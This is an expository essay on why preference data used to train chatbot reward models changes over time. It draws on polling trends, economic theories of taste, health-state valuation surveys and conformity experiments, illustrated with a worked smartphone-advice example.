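Over the whole period, change within cohorts accounts for 58% of the rise and cohort replacement for 37%. The remaining 5% arises because straight lines fit the data imperfectly. Before 1991 the two processes nearly cancelled out, so the national figure barely changed.

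The split is approximate. When Kranjac and Wagmiller used all four answer categories instead of only "not wrong at all", the shares became 52% and 45%. The regression also can't separate the effects of ageing from those of the times or of a person's generation, and it compares new samples from each cohort rather than following the same people. On same-sex marriage itself, *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020) uses GSS data from 1988 to 2018 and also attributes the rise mainly to changes that affected people of all ages. Together with the evidence from Kiley and Vaisey's panels, this makes a strong case that many Americans changed their minds.

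Support for legalising marijuana also rose sharply over these years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs of lasting individual change and attribute the recent rise mainly to cohort replacement. Their method could have missed a uniform shift in everyone's opinion, but if they are right, the two similar trends had different causes.

### The decline since 2022

Support for same-sex marriage has since fallen. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts it at 65% in May 2026, down from 71% in 2022 and 2023. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that the poll covered 1,001 adults and has a margin of error of 4 points. A 6-point gap between two polls of that size is only slightly larger than chance would often produce. But Gallup's figure has dropped every year since 2023, and Downey's *Sexual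 morality* finds that opposition to same-sex relations in the GSS has risen slightly since 2020.

Cohort replacement can't explain the 6-point fall in support for same-sex marriage since 2022, because it is still raising support. In the 2026 poll, 78% of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. If newcomers replaced 2% of adults each year, that gap would have added about 2 points since 2022. Support among people who were adults throughout must then have fallen by about 8 points, unless Gallup is now reaching different kinds of people.

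The decline is steepest among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Support fell from 73% to 67% among independents and stayed at 87% among Democrats. These declines could reflect people changing party as well as people changing their minds. Suppose a group of moderate Republicans, 65% of whom support same-sex marriage, start calling themselves independents. Even if nobody changes their view of marriage, support will fall among Republicans, who have lost some of their more supportive members, and among independents, because the newcomers are less supportive than independents were in 2022.

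Party switching can't lower the national figure, so it isn't the full explanation. It could still account for part of the Republican drop, and Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change in party affiliation than in any other political question they studied. Polls also differ on how far Republican support has fallen. PRRI's *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States* put it at 50% in 2024, while Gallup found about 40% a year later.

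### Reweighting to a fixed population

Pollsters correct for composition effects by weighting their samples, and developers can do the same with labels. The developer chooses a target population and gives each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the target divided by its share of the pool. To restore the 2022 age mix in the smartphone example, each younger rater of 2026 gets a weight of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and each older rater gets 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. The share preferring the permissive reply becomes

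$$0.60 \times 82\% + 0.40 \times 42\% = 66\%$$

After the adjustment, the fall from 64% to 58% becomes a rise from 64% to 66%. To train a reward model on the adjusted data, the developer multiplies the loss for each label by the rater's weight.

Weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because a few heavily weighted raters have more influence on the result. With these weights, 200 raters give an estimate about as precise as 171 unweighted raters would. If the vendor recruits no younger raters in 2026, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

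The estimated change can also depend on the target age mix used for weighting. Weighting both years to the 2026 mix gives a rise from 56% to 58%. The gain is 2 points with either year's mix only because both age groups moved equally. If only younger raters had moved, by 5 points, the gain would be 3 points with the 2022 mix and 2 points with the 2026 mix. For a chatbot with a national audience, the national population is a more sensible target than either year's pool of raters.

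Developers should avoid weighting by traits that can change along with the answer. Suppose many raters have come to worry about screen time and so now prefer the restrictive reply. Weighting the 2026 pool to match the 2022 share of worried raters would erase a real change of mind. Gallup faces this problem because it weights by party identification as well as by age, sex, race, education and region. It limits the problem by taking its party targets from its three most recent polls, so the targets can change as people switch parties.

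Reweighting can fail completely when the records omit the trait that matters. Suppose that 50% of parents and 70% of other raters prefer the permissive reply in both 2022 and 2026. Parents make up 30% of the pool in 2022 and 60% in 2026, so overall support falls from 64% to 58% without anyone changing their mind. The vendor recorded each rater's age but didn't ask about children. If the age mix stayed the same and parents are equally common among younger and older raters, support falls from 64% to 58% in both age groups. Weighting by age then changes nothing, and the decline looks just like a change of opinion. The developer would have to ask the 2022 raters again to discover that they still split 64 to 36.

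## How changed circumstances alter preferences

Suppose the same raters answered the smartphone question in 2022 and 2026, and after correcting for the noise floor, the developer concludes that some of them moved towards the restrictive reply. Between the two dates, local schools banned phones. The ban may have made phones less useful for getting what parents already wanted, such as a child who is safe, rested and in touch with friends. Or living with the ban may have changed what parents want. If the schools lift the ban, the 2022 answers should return in the first case but might not in the second.

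### The case for stable tastes

Two Chicago economists made the strongest case that wants stay put. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, so that economists should explain changed choices by changes in prices and incomes. To make this work they interpret "prices" broadly. In their theory, people don't ultimately want the goods they buy. They want things they produce with those goods, such as health or the enjoyment of music. In simplified form:

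$$U = U(Z_1, Z_2, \ldots), \qquad Z_i = f_i(x_i, t_i, S_i)$$

Here $U$ is a person's satisfaction, and each $Z_i$ is something they ultimately want, which they produce from purchased goods $x_i$, time $t_i$, and skill and knowledge $S_i$. The function $U$ represents the person's tastes and stays fixed, but everything else can change, and their choices change with it.

Their main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music people hear, the more they want to hear. Stigler and Becker explain this without a change in taste. They argue that listening builds skill, which lowers the cost of enjoyment. Suppose that enjoyment equals hours of listening multiplied by skill, and that an hour is worth $12 to the listener. For a beginner with a skill of 1, a unit of enjoyment costs $12 in time. When skill reaches 3, a unit costs only $4, so the listener consumes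 more. If consumption rises from 5 units a week to 20, listening time rises from 5 hours to about 6.7, and an observer would think the listener had grown fonder of music. If consumption rises only to 12 units, listening time falls to 4 hours, and the observer would think the listener had grown less fond of music, though the listener's tastes haven't changed in either case.

Each dose of heroin makes later euphoria harder to produce, so a user needs more heroin to get the same effect. A user who is unwilling to give up much euphoria will keep taking more heroin, even though the euphoria still declines.

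New information also changes what people expect to get for their money. Stigler and Becker point out that berries aren't food to someone who doesn't know whether they are poisonous. They treat advertising as a source of knowledge, "real or fancied", about what a product does. If a buyer believes that a $6 jar of tablets provides two units of health, each unit costs $3. If an advertisement convinces the buyer that the jar provides three units, the price per unit falls to $2. The buyer may then buy more tablets while valuing health the same as before.

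In the smartphone example, the theory implies that parents rank the two replies by what a phone would do for their child. A school ban makes the phone less useful, and news about sleep may make it look more harmful. Either change could cut support for the permissive reply from 64% to 58% even if every parent still weighs safety, friendship and sleep as before. The labels record only how parents ranked the replies, so they can't show whether those weights changed.

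The theory's flexibility is also a weakness, because an economist can nearly always explain a changed choice by supposing some unobserved skill, cost or belief. Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove the thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. Before publication, the journal's editor told them that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not appear to generate refutable hypotheses.

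They do predict, for example, that a permanent change in circumstances will alter young people's behaviour more than old people's, because old people have more invested in the old ways and fewer years in which to profit from learning new ones. Kiley and Vaisey's panel data give this patchy support at best, since younger adults updated more than older ones on only some questions.

### The case that experience changes wants

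In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) argues that markets, workplaces and other institutions help shape people's values and tastes as well as their incentives. He defines preferences as reasons for behaviour, which include values and habits as well as likes and dislikes. To tell a changed preference from a changed incentive, he proposes checking whether the change carries over into situations that the institution doesn't reach. If a school's phone ban changed only how useful phones are, parents should give the same advice about a games console at home as they did before the ban. If the ban made them warier of screens in general, their advice about the console should change too.

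Bowles describes an experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and then measured attitudes with no obvious connection to the tasks. In less than four hours, the tasks changed both their beliefs about how best to organise a work group and their abstract values about the individual and society. Bowles adds a hypothetical case from the psychologist Leon Festinger, in which a factory worker becomes a foreman. Giving orders conflicts with the opinions the worker formed while taking orders, and the worker resolves the conflict by adopting the opinions of other foremen.

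In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) tested the effects of markets in an experiment. Competition encouraged participants to act opportunistically, and taking part in the market made them less concerned about others. Bowles would count only the second effect as a changed preference, because competition can make people bargain harder without changing their preferences.

Bowles admits that the evidence for most of these effects would not convince a confirmed sceptic. An attitude that shifts within four hours may shift back as quickly, so Breer and Locke's result is better evidence that work can change what people say they value than that it permanently changes their values.

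### Market crashes, habits and sour grapes

Longer-lasting effects appear in people's finances. In *Depression Babies* (2011), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used US household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to ask whether people who have lived through poor stock-market returns avoid risk. For each household they calculated an average of the returns over the respondent's lifetime, giving the return $k$ years ago a weight of

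$$w(k) = \frac{(\text{age}-k)^\lambda}{\sum_{j=1}^{\text{age}-1} (\text{age}-j)^\lambda}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, estimated from the data, sets how much each year counts in the average of the returns a person has lived through. A positive value gives recent years more weight. If $\lambda$ is 1, last year's return makes up 6.7% of the average for a 30-year-old and 3.3% for a 60-year-old, so a crash last year changes the younger person's average twice as much.

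People who had experienced low returns reported less willingness to take financial risks, were less likely to own stocks, and put less of their money into stocks if they owned any. Malmendier and Nagel controlled for age and survey year, so the result doesn't simply reflect older people's caution or widespread worry in a particular year. But people with poor experiences were also more pessimistic about future returns, so Stigler and Becker could say that people learn from a crash to expect less from stocks, while their taste for risk stays the same. The lower reported willingness to take risks suggests that tastes changed too, though people who expect stocks to do badly may also answer cautiously when asked about risk.

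Habit can make choices lag behind circumstances. Stigler and Becker explain it as a way to save effort. Take a shopper who buys one item at a time and can either search for the best price or return to the same shop. If a search costs $C$, the item costs $p$, and the price at the usual shop worsens by a fraction $\delta$ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is approximately

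$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

With a search cost of $10, an item price of $5 and a drift of 1% per purchase, the shopper should search once every 20 purchases. In between, the shopper will stay loyal to a shop that is no longer the cheapest, and this loyalty is not evidence of taste. Raters may likewise keep giving their usual advice about phones for some time after a school ban, because working out a new answer takes effort.

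Bowles cites evidence for another kind of habit, in which people come to like something simply because they have met it often. In the formula, cutting the search cost to $2.50 halves the interval to 10 purchases. A habit that saves effort should therefore weaken when a developer makes reconsidering easier, for instance by showing the new facts beside the question, but a liking that grew from repetition should persist.

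People may also stop wanting what they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster named this process after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to what a person can get. For Elster, the adjustment happens without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate effort to want less. It also differs from learning. Someone who tries city life and finds they prefer the country will probably keep that preference when both are available, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option becomes available.

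If a child's school bans phones, a parent might adapt in this way and come to believe that a 12-year-old is better off without one because the child can't use it for most of the day anyway. Adaptation can also raise standards, such as when raters get used to better chatbots and expect more of each reply.

### Predicting one's own changes

People seem to be poor judges of whether their answers will last, so a developer who relies on raters' own predictions to save money may be misled. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported six studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. They compared, for example, the changes 20-year-olds predicted with those 30-year-olds remembered. At every age, people predicted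 less change in their personality, core values and preferences, such as their favourite music, than people a decade older recalled. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion.

Critics object that the 20-year-olds and the 30-year-olds are different people, and that the 30-year-olds may misremember what they were like. The researchers partly answered the second objection by comparing their personality results with changes that earlier research had measured, and by asking about favourites, which people should remember more easily than traits.

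A harder objection to answer is that subtracting a person's current score from the score she predicts can understate how much she expects to change. Suppose a woman rates her sociability at 5 and expects it to move two points over ten years, with equal chances of going up or down. Her best single prediction is still 5, so a researcher who subtracts one score from the other will record an expected change of zero. Asking only whether a preference will change doesn't fully solve the problem. If she has ten favourites and each has a 40% chance of changing, her best guess for each is that it will stay the same. She would then predict no changes, even though she expects about four.

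People may therefore understand how much they will change better than the studies suggest. Asking them for probabilities rather than single predictions would help settle this. Either way, a rater's statement that a label will hold for years is weak evidence that it will. A developer learns more by asking the original question again.

### Why patients and the public value illness differently

Health economists have collected value data for decades, and have had to deal with the effects of both adaptation and age on those data. To compare treatments, they need a number for how good or bad it is to live in a given state of health. On the usual scale, full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states that people consider worse than death are negative. One way to get the number is the time trade-off. If someone finds ten years in a state of illness as good as seven years in full health, that state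 has a value of 0.7. Multiplying the value by the years lived in the state gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

Patients often give their own condition a higher value than the public gives a description of it. *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* (Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2010) combined 30 studies in which both patients and other people valued health states. Across the time trade-off studies, patients' values were 0.05 higher on average. The gap was 0.02 when both groups valued a written description, and 0.24 when patients valued their own health. A gap of 0.24 means that patients would give up 2.4 fewer years out of ten to escape the condition than other people say they themselves would.

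The larger figure comes from only three estimates, and Peeters and Stiggelbout say that others should confirm it before anyone draws conclusions. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) had earlier analyzed fewer studies and reached the conclusion in their title, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*. The gap can also go the other way. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* notes some evidence that people with experience of mental illness give mental health problems lower values than the public does, at least when both groups judge hypothetical states.

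Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 articles that argue about which group's values are more accurate. Part of the gap may come from mistakes by the public. A short description of an illness leaves most of life out. It draws attention to what the patient has lost and to the shock of becoming ill, so healthy people overlook the parts of life that would go on as before. They also tend to ignore how well people adapt. The articles describe several forms of adaptation, which correspond to different theories of preference change:

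- **Better skills.** Patients become more adept at using the abilities they still have. As with Stigler and Becker's music lover, their wants stay the same and become easier to satisfy.
- **New activities.** A former cyclist who is now paraplegic takes up wheelchair exercise. The goal of staying fit hasn't changed, only the means.
- **New goals.** Patients lose interest in some of their old aims and acquire others. This is a change in preferences of the kind Bowles describes.
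- **Stoicism.** Patients let their happiness depend only on what they can still achieve. If this happens without their noticing, it is Elster's sour grapes.

A patient who rates life with a disability at 0.8 may have adapted in any of these ways, and the rating alone doesn't show which. Health agencies disagree about whose ratings to use, partly because they disagree about whether adaptive preferences should count. According to Helgesson and colleagues, Sweden's agency for medicines prefers ratings from people who have the condition, while the agency for England and Wales uses ratings from the public.

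### Britain's 1993 valuation survey

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service. It relies on a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, that asks patients about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula called a value set turns their answers into a number on a scale from the worst possible state to full health. Researchers build the value set from interviews with the public, so it plays much the same role in NICE's decisions as a reward model does in training a chatbot.

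The interviews behind Britain's value set took place in 1993, and NICE used the results from its earliest appraisals. In 2009 the questionnaire's developers introduced a version with five possible answers to each question instead of three. Researchers published English values for it in 2018, but in its *Position statement* NICE told companies not to use them and to convert the new answers to the old scale. NICE kept using the values from the 1993 interviews for several more years because an independent review had raised concerns about the 2018 data and the statistical model.

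The replacement value set, reported in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026), is based on time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults. The interviews ran from January to September 2023, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a plain-language summary of the study. Anxiety or depression and usual activities affect the values more, relative to the other dimensions, than they did in the old set. The value of the worst state barely changed, from −0.594 to −0.567. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August that it would adopt the new values, about three years after the new data were collected and 33 years after the old data were.

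NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes what would have happened to 39 past decisions under the new values:

| Type of medicine | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| Cancer | −12% |
| Other conditions, extends life | −9% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | +59% |

The medicines in the last row treat conditions such as migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. The pattern makes sense if the new values for living with illness are mostly higher. They appear to be, since total QALYs rose in every appraisal. Suppose the value of a condition rises from 0.5 to 0.65. A drug that gives patients an extra year with the condition now provides 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.5, which helps those patients by cutting the drug's cost per QALY by 23%. A drug that cures the condition for a year now provides only 0.35 QALYs instead of 0.5, which hurts the patients who need it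 by raising its cost per QALY by 43%.

NICE argues that what people consider important about their health is likely to have changed since the 1990s, because healthcare, the population and public awareness have changed. That may be right, but comparing the two British surveys can't show how much preferences changed, because the questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model changed too.

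In *Is There a Shelf Life for EQ-5D Value Sets*, Liao, Yang and Luo compared health-preference surveys taken about a decade apart in China and Singapore. In the more recent surveys, pain had become the most heavily weighted problem in both countries, ahead of mobility in China and of anxiety or depression in Singapore. They warn that better survey technology and a changed population may explain part of the difference. But the population's mix of ages and genders probably matters little, since researchers who reweighted older value sets from three countries to match more recent populations found a negligible effect.

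The comparison is cleaner for the United States, because surveys in 2002 and 2017 used the same questionnaire and, for states better than death, the same time trade-off method. Law, Pickard and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Specific Differences in Stated Preferences for Health in the United States*, adjusted for demographic changes and found that values for these states had risen by 0.05, meaning that people in 2017 would give up about half a year less out of ten to avoid poor health. Values for states worse than death appeared to fall, but the method for measuring them had changed, and the size of the fall depended heavily on how the researchers converted the older answers.

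In Denmark, the values people gave to health states hardly changed between 2019 and 2024, despite the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Jensen, Sørensen and colleagues, in *Stability of Danish Population Health Preferences Over Time*, found no significant difference in the average value of any of ten health states. With only 100 time trade-off interviews in 2024, they could easily have missed a shift as small as the American one.

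Britain's experience of the pandemic is harder to read. Webb, Kind and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 and EQ-5D-5L health state valuation*, describe their earlier finding that people rated the worst health state higher in spring 2020 than in 2018, and rated both full health and being dead lower. Participants gave these ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted them with the formula

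$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{rating of state} - \text{rating of dead}}{\text{rating of full health} - \text{rating of dead}}$$

Someone who rates the worst state at 10, being dead at 5 and full health at 100 gives the worst state a value of about 0.05. If their rating for being dead falls to 0, the value rises to 0.10, even though they still rate that state at 10. A change in how people see death can therefore look like a change in how they see illness.

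To check whether the pandemic was responsible, Webb and colleagues analysed 2,599 survey responses from 2020. People who said COVID-19 had affected their health rated the worst state about 5 to 6 points higher, whether the effect was good or bad. But the numbers of cases and deaths in a person's region made no significant difference. The pandemic may have changed some people's valuations, though the severity of the local outbreak doesn't seem to have driven the change.

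None of these comparisons across years tracked the same people. Even the American rise may be partly due to cohort replacement, since a 50-year-old in 2017 was born 15 years later than a 50-year-old in 2002.

### Asking again under the old circumstances

A developer can test whether changed circumstances account for a change in labels by restoring the old circumstances in the question. In the smartphone example, the developer randomly assigns half of the 2026 raters to see the original question and half to see it with an added sentence asking them to suppose that the child's school allows phones, as local schools did in 2022. If 58% of the first group and 64% of the second prefer the permissive reply, the ban is enough to explain the fall, and the underlying taste may not have changed. If the figure is 58% in both groups, the developer should look for another cause. If it is 61% in the second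 group, that would suggest the ban explains about half of the fall.

The test needs about 1,000 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 58% and 64% at the usual 5% significance level. Larger effects can be detected with fewer raters, and a few added words can have a large effect. Australians in one survey judged 15.5% of health states to be worse than death when asked to compare the states with immediate death. The figure rose to 32.5% when the question described a patient with three months to live and little support.

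Raters may not return to their old answer even if their tastes are stable. Those who have read about phones and sleep since 2022 still know what they read when they are asked to suppose that the school allows phones. They also keep the skills they have acquired, such as those from four years of arranging a child's life without a phone. In Stigler and Becker's terms, the question restores the old prices but not the old knowledge and skill, so the answer stays at 58% even though parents want the same things for their children as before.

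The old answer can also return when tastes have changed. If parents talked themselves out of wanting phones because of the ban, imagining a school without a ban may bring the old preference back, as Elster would expect. Some raters may also guess the purpose of the added sentence and give the answer it seems to suggest. To check for this, the developer can show a third group an equally prominent sentence about something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the school uniform, and see whether the answers change.

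Imagining a circumstance also differs from living in it. Patients and the public nearly agree when both judge a description, but differ most when patients judge their own lives. So raters told to imagine a school without a ban may miss much of what made 2022 different, or may give the ban too much weight because the question has just drawn their attention to it.

Where possible, the developer should compare how support changed in school districts that banned phones and in districts that never did, using the same raters in both years so that differences between the districts' parents matter less. Suppose support fell by 9 points where schools banned phones and by 1 point where they didn't. That would be good evidence that the ban mattered, though it wouldn't show whether the ban changed what parents want or only how useful a phone is. If support fell by 6 points in both, the ban is unlikely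 to be the main cause, and the developer should find out what parents have been hearing from one another.

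## How other people alter what someone wants and says

A parent who preferred the permissive reply in 2022 and the restrictive one in 2026 may have listened to other parents in the meantime. Perhaps most families on the street made their children wait until 14 for a phone, and the parent concluded that those families knew something about phones. Perhaps the parent had no strong view and went along with the neighbours to stay on good terms. Or perhaps the parent still thinks a 12-year-old should have a phone but has stopped saying so.

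The label is the same in each case, but the parents would behave differently once the neighbours could no longer hear them. A parent who had learned something would keep the new view, while one who had been hiding a contrary view would go back to expressing it. A parent who had conformed for approval could do either, because people who go along with a view for long enough sometimes come to hold it.

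Psychologists call learning from others informational influence. *Fatigued individuals show increased conformity in virtual meetings* gives the usual definition from Deutsch and Gerard, in which a person accepts what someone else says as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person conforms to what someone else expects. This can change what people say without changing their preferences.

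### Learning from other people's choices

The best-known experiment on learning from others' choices is the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to play, rated each from one to five stars while listening, and could then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided the people who saw these counts among eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero.

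In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. Which songs did well also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. The independent group's favourites rarely did badly and its least favourite songs rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. In an example Watts later gave in the *New York Times Magazine*, a song that ranked 26th in the independent group came first in one world and 40th in another.

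If raters can see one another's choices, their labels are like the downloads from one of these worlds. A clear majority for one reply may partly reflect who voted first, and most of a similar group of raters starting over might prefer a different one.

Nobody was watching the participants, so a wish for approval is an unlikely explanation. But the download counts may have influenced which songs people played, and people rarely download a song they haven't tried. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone liked a song more because others had downloaded it. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, swapped the counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the best songs tended to regain their popularity.

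Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) ran a similar test on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly chose some of 101,281 comments to receive an artificial first vote. According to MIT News, an artificial up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up. If 10 in 100 readers would normally have done so, about 13 would after the artificial vote. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. An artificial down-vote led to more down-votes, but it also led other readers to correct it with up-votes, and the two effects cancelled out.

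An early up-vote could also raise a comment's rating by attracting more generous voters (a composition effect). Taylor's 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias found little sign of this, because repeated observations of the same users showed that the share of up-votes changed within groups of users. But a vote doesn't show whether the reader came to think better of the comment or just joined in. Early up-votes raised ratings for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT or general news, and there is no settled explanation for the difference.

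### Going along with a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often repeated an obviously wrong answer after hearing others give it. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 students in Bern. Each student sat with five accomplices of the researchers, and all six said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. In six of the ten rounds, the accomplices gave the same wrong answer. The students repeated it 33% of the time, close to the 36.8% that Asch reported. When the accomplices answered correctly, almost no student made a mistake.

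The students may have doubted their eyes, or they may have seen the right answer and been reluctant to stand out. *Manufacturing Pessimism* makes this point about Asch's own results and adds that his participants answered independently about 68% of the time. A researcher can separate the two motives by paying for correct answers, which gives students a reason to contradict the group only if they think it is wrong. Franzen and Mader paid half of their students one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The error rate was 25% among the paid students and 33% among the others, which suggests that some unpaid students gave answers they knew were wrong. The paid students' remaining errors are harder to interpret, since one franc may be too little to make up for the embarrassment of disagreeing.

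In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader review, payment reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. That makes sense if people treat others' answers as evidence when they can't judge for themselves. Choosing between two long replies about an unfamiliar subject is probably more like the hard task.

Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions. The accomplices all said yes to a given question in some sessions and no in others:

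| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Students saying yes when the group said yes | Students saying yes when the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| Employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average gap is 38 percentage points. On trade unions, 28% of students said no even when the group said yes, and 29% said yes even when the group said no. If nobody set out to defy the group, the other 43% would have given whichever answer the group gave. Some of them would have agreed with the group anyway. No students answered alone, so the experiment can't show how many spoke against their own view.

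An older, smaller study by Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader also describe, did include people who answered alone. Of these, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of people under group pressure. Neither study shows whether the pressure had a lasting effect. The Bern students also answered in front of strangers, on moderate questions they may rarely have thought about, so people with firm views might resist more.

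*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* uses a design that separates learning from conforming more precisely. Participants imagine that they are assistant physicians deciding between illnesses A and B. They see one symptom and up to three colleagues' diagnoses, all equally reliable. Suppose each piece of information is right with probability $p$ and the illnesses are equally common. If $n_a$ pieces point to A and $n_b$ to B, then

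$$P(A) = \frac{p^{\,n_a-n_b}}{p^{\,n_a-n_b} + (1-p)^{\,n_a-n_b}}$$

With $p$ at 0.7, a symptom pointing to A and two colleagues who say B, the probability of A is 0.3, so siding with the colleagues is good reasoning. With only one colleague who says B, the probability of A is 0.5, so there is no reason to trust the colleague over the symptom. A participant who keeps siding with the colleague in that case either wants approval or wrongly assumes that colleagues know better.

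### What people think others approve of

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect it of them. Those beliefs can change while everyone's own opinion stays the same. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five rounds before and after the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. They asked participants about their own attitudes and about what other Americans thought. After the ruling, participants believed that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes didn't change. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) adds that the new perception lasted for weeks and that people of all political ideologies shared it.

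*The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the same research group, reports that perceived support jumped by twice as much as personal support had risen over the previous 15 years. This can't be a comparison in percentage points, because personal support rose by about 25 points in 15 years at the rate Rosenfeld measured, and perceived support is unlikely to have jumped 50 points in a few weeks. The size of the change is therefore less certain than its direction.

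Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment before the ruling, telling some of its 1,673 participants that experts thought a favourable ruling likely and others that experts thought it unlikely. People who expected a favourable ruling thought the public was more supportive, and in this experiment they also expressed more support themselves. So signals about a norm can change the opinions people report, at least for the few minutes it takes to complete a questionnaire. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard suggests that personal opinions are harder to change because they are tied to other beliefs, such as religious ones. The survey ended about four weeks after the ruling, too early to detect any slower effect on attitudes.

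A Supreme Court ruling can also shift perceived public opinion away from the Court's position. In June 2022 the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, against majority opinion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, found that people then perceived more public support for legal abortion than they had a few weeks earlier, by 2.4 points in a panel and 2.0 points in separate samples. Personal support for legal abortion didn't change significantly in the panel, but it rose by 2.6 points in the separate samples. Clark and colleagues argue that people were responding to news coverage of opposition to the ruling. That explanation would also fit the 2015 result, since widespread celebrations followed that ruling, but neither study varied the coverage to test it.

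In the smartphone example, a school ban could act as a signal of this kind. Even if the ban didn't change how useful phones are, it might convince parents that other parents disapprove of them. The developer can check for this by asking raters which reply they prefer and, separately, which reply they think most parents would prefer. If only the second answer has changed since 2022, raters' perception of the norm has changed before their own preferences have.

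### Views people keep to themselves

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification for stating a preference other than one's own because of social pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. Their silence makes the opposition look even weaker, which gives others a reason to stay silent. A government can therefore seem secure until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly stronger, and then lose its support quickly.

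People can also misjudge what others privately think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same part of the city. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then offered a prize for the best guess of how many others in the session had agreed. Although the men knew, on average, half of the others in their session, about three-quarters of them guessed too low.

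The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who weren't told the number, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 points higher among those who were told, and the increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the rest. The researchers couldn't detect an effect on whether the wives had such a job. The husbands reported these later outcomes, and the researchers lost about a quarter of the sample between the two surveys.

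In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company recruiting interviewers told some of the women that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. Among women who weren't told this, 18% chose a better-paid job interviewing people in shopping malls over the same work from home. The share was 15 percentage points higher among those who were told.

If men feared the researchers' disapproval, the 87% could itself reflect falsified answers. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this with a list experiment in a national survey of about 1,500 men. Half of the men saw a list of policy positions and said only how many they supported, not which. For some of them, the list also included the statement about women's work. For example, if men with the shorter list supported 2.1 positions on average and those with the longer list supported 2.9, the difference would mean that 80% supported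 the extra statement, without revealing any individual's view. The survey's actual estimate was also 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

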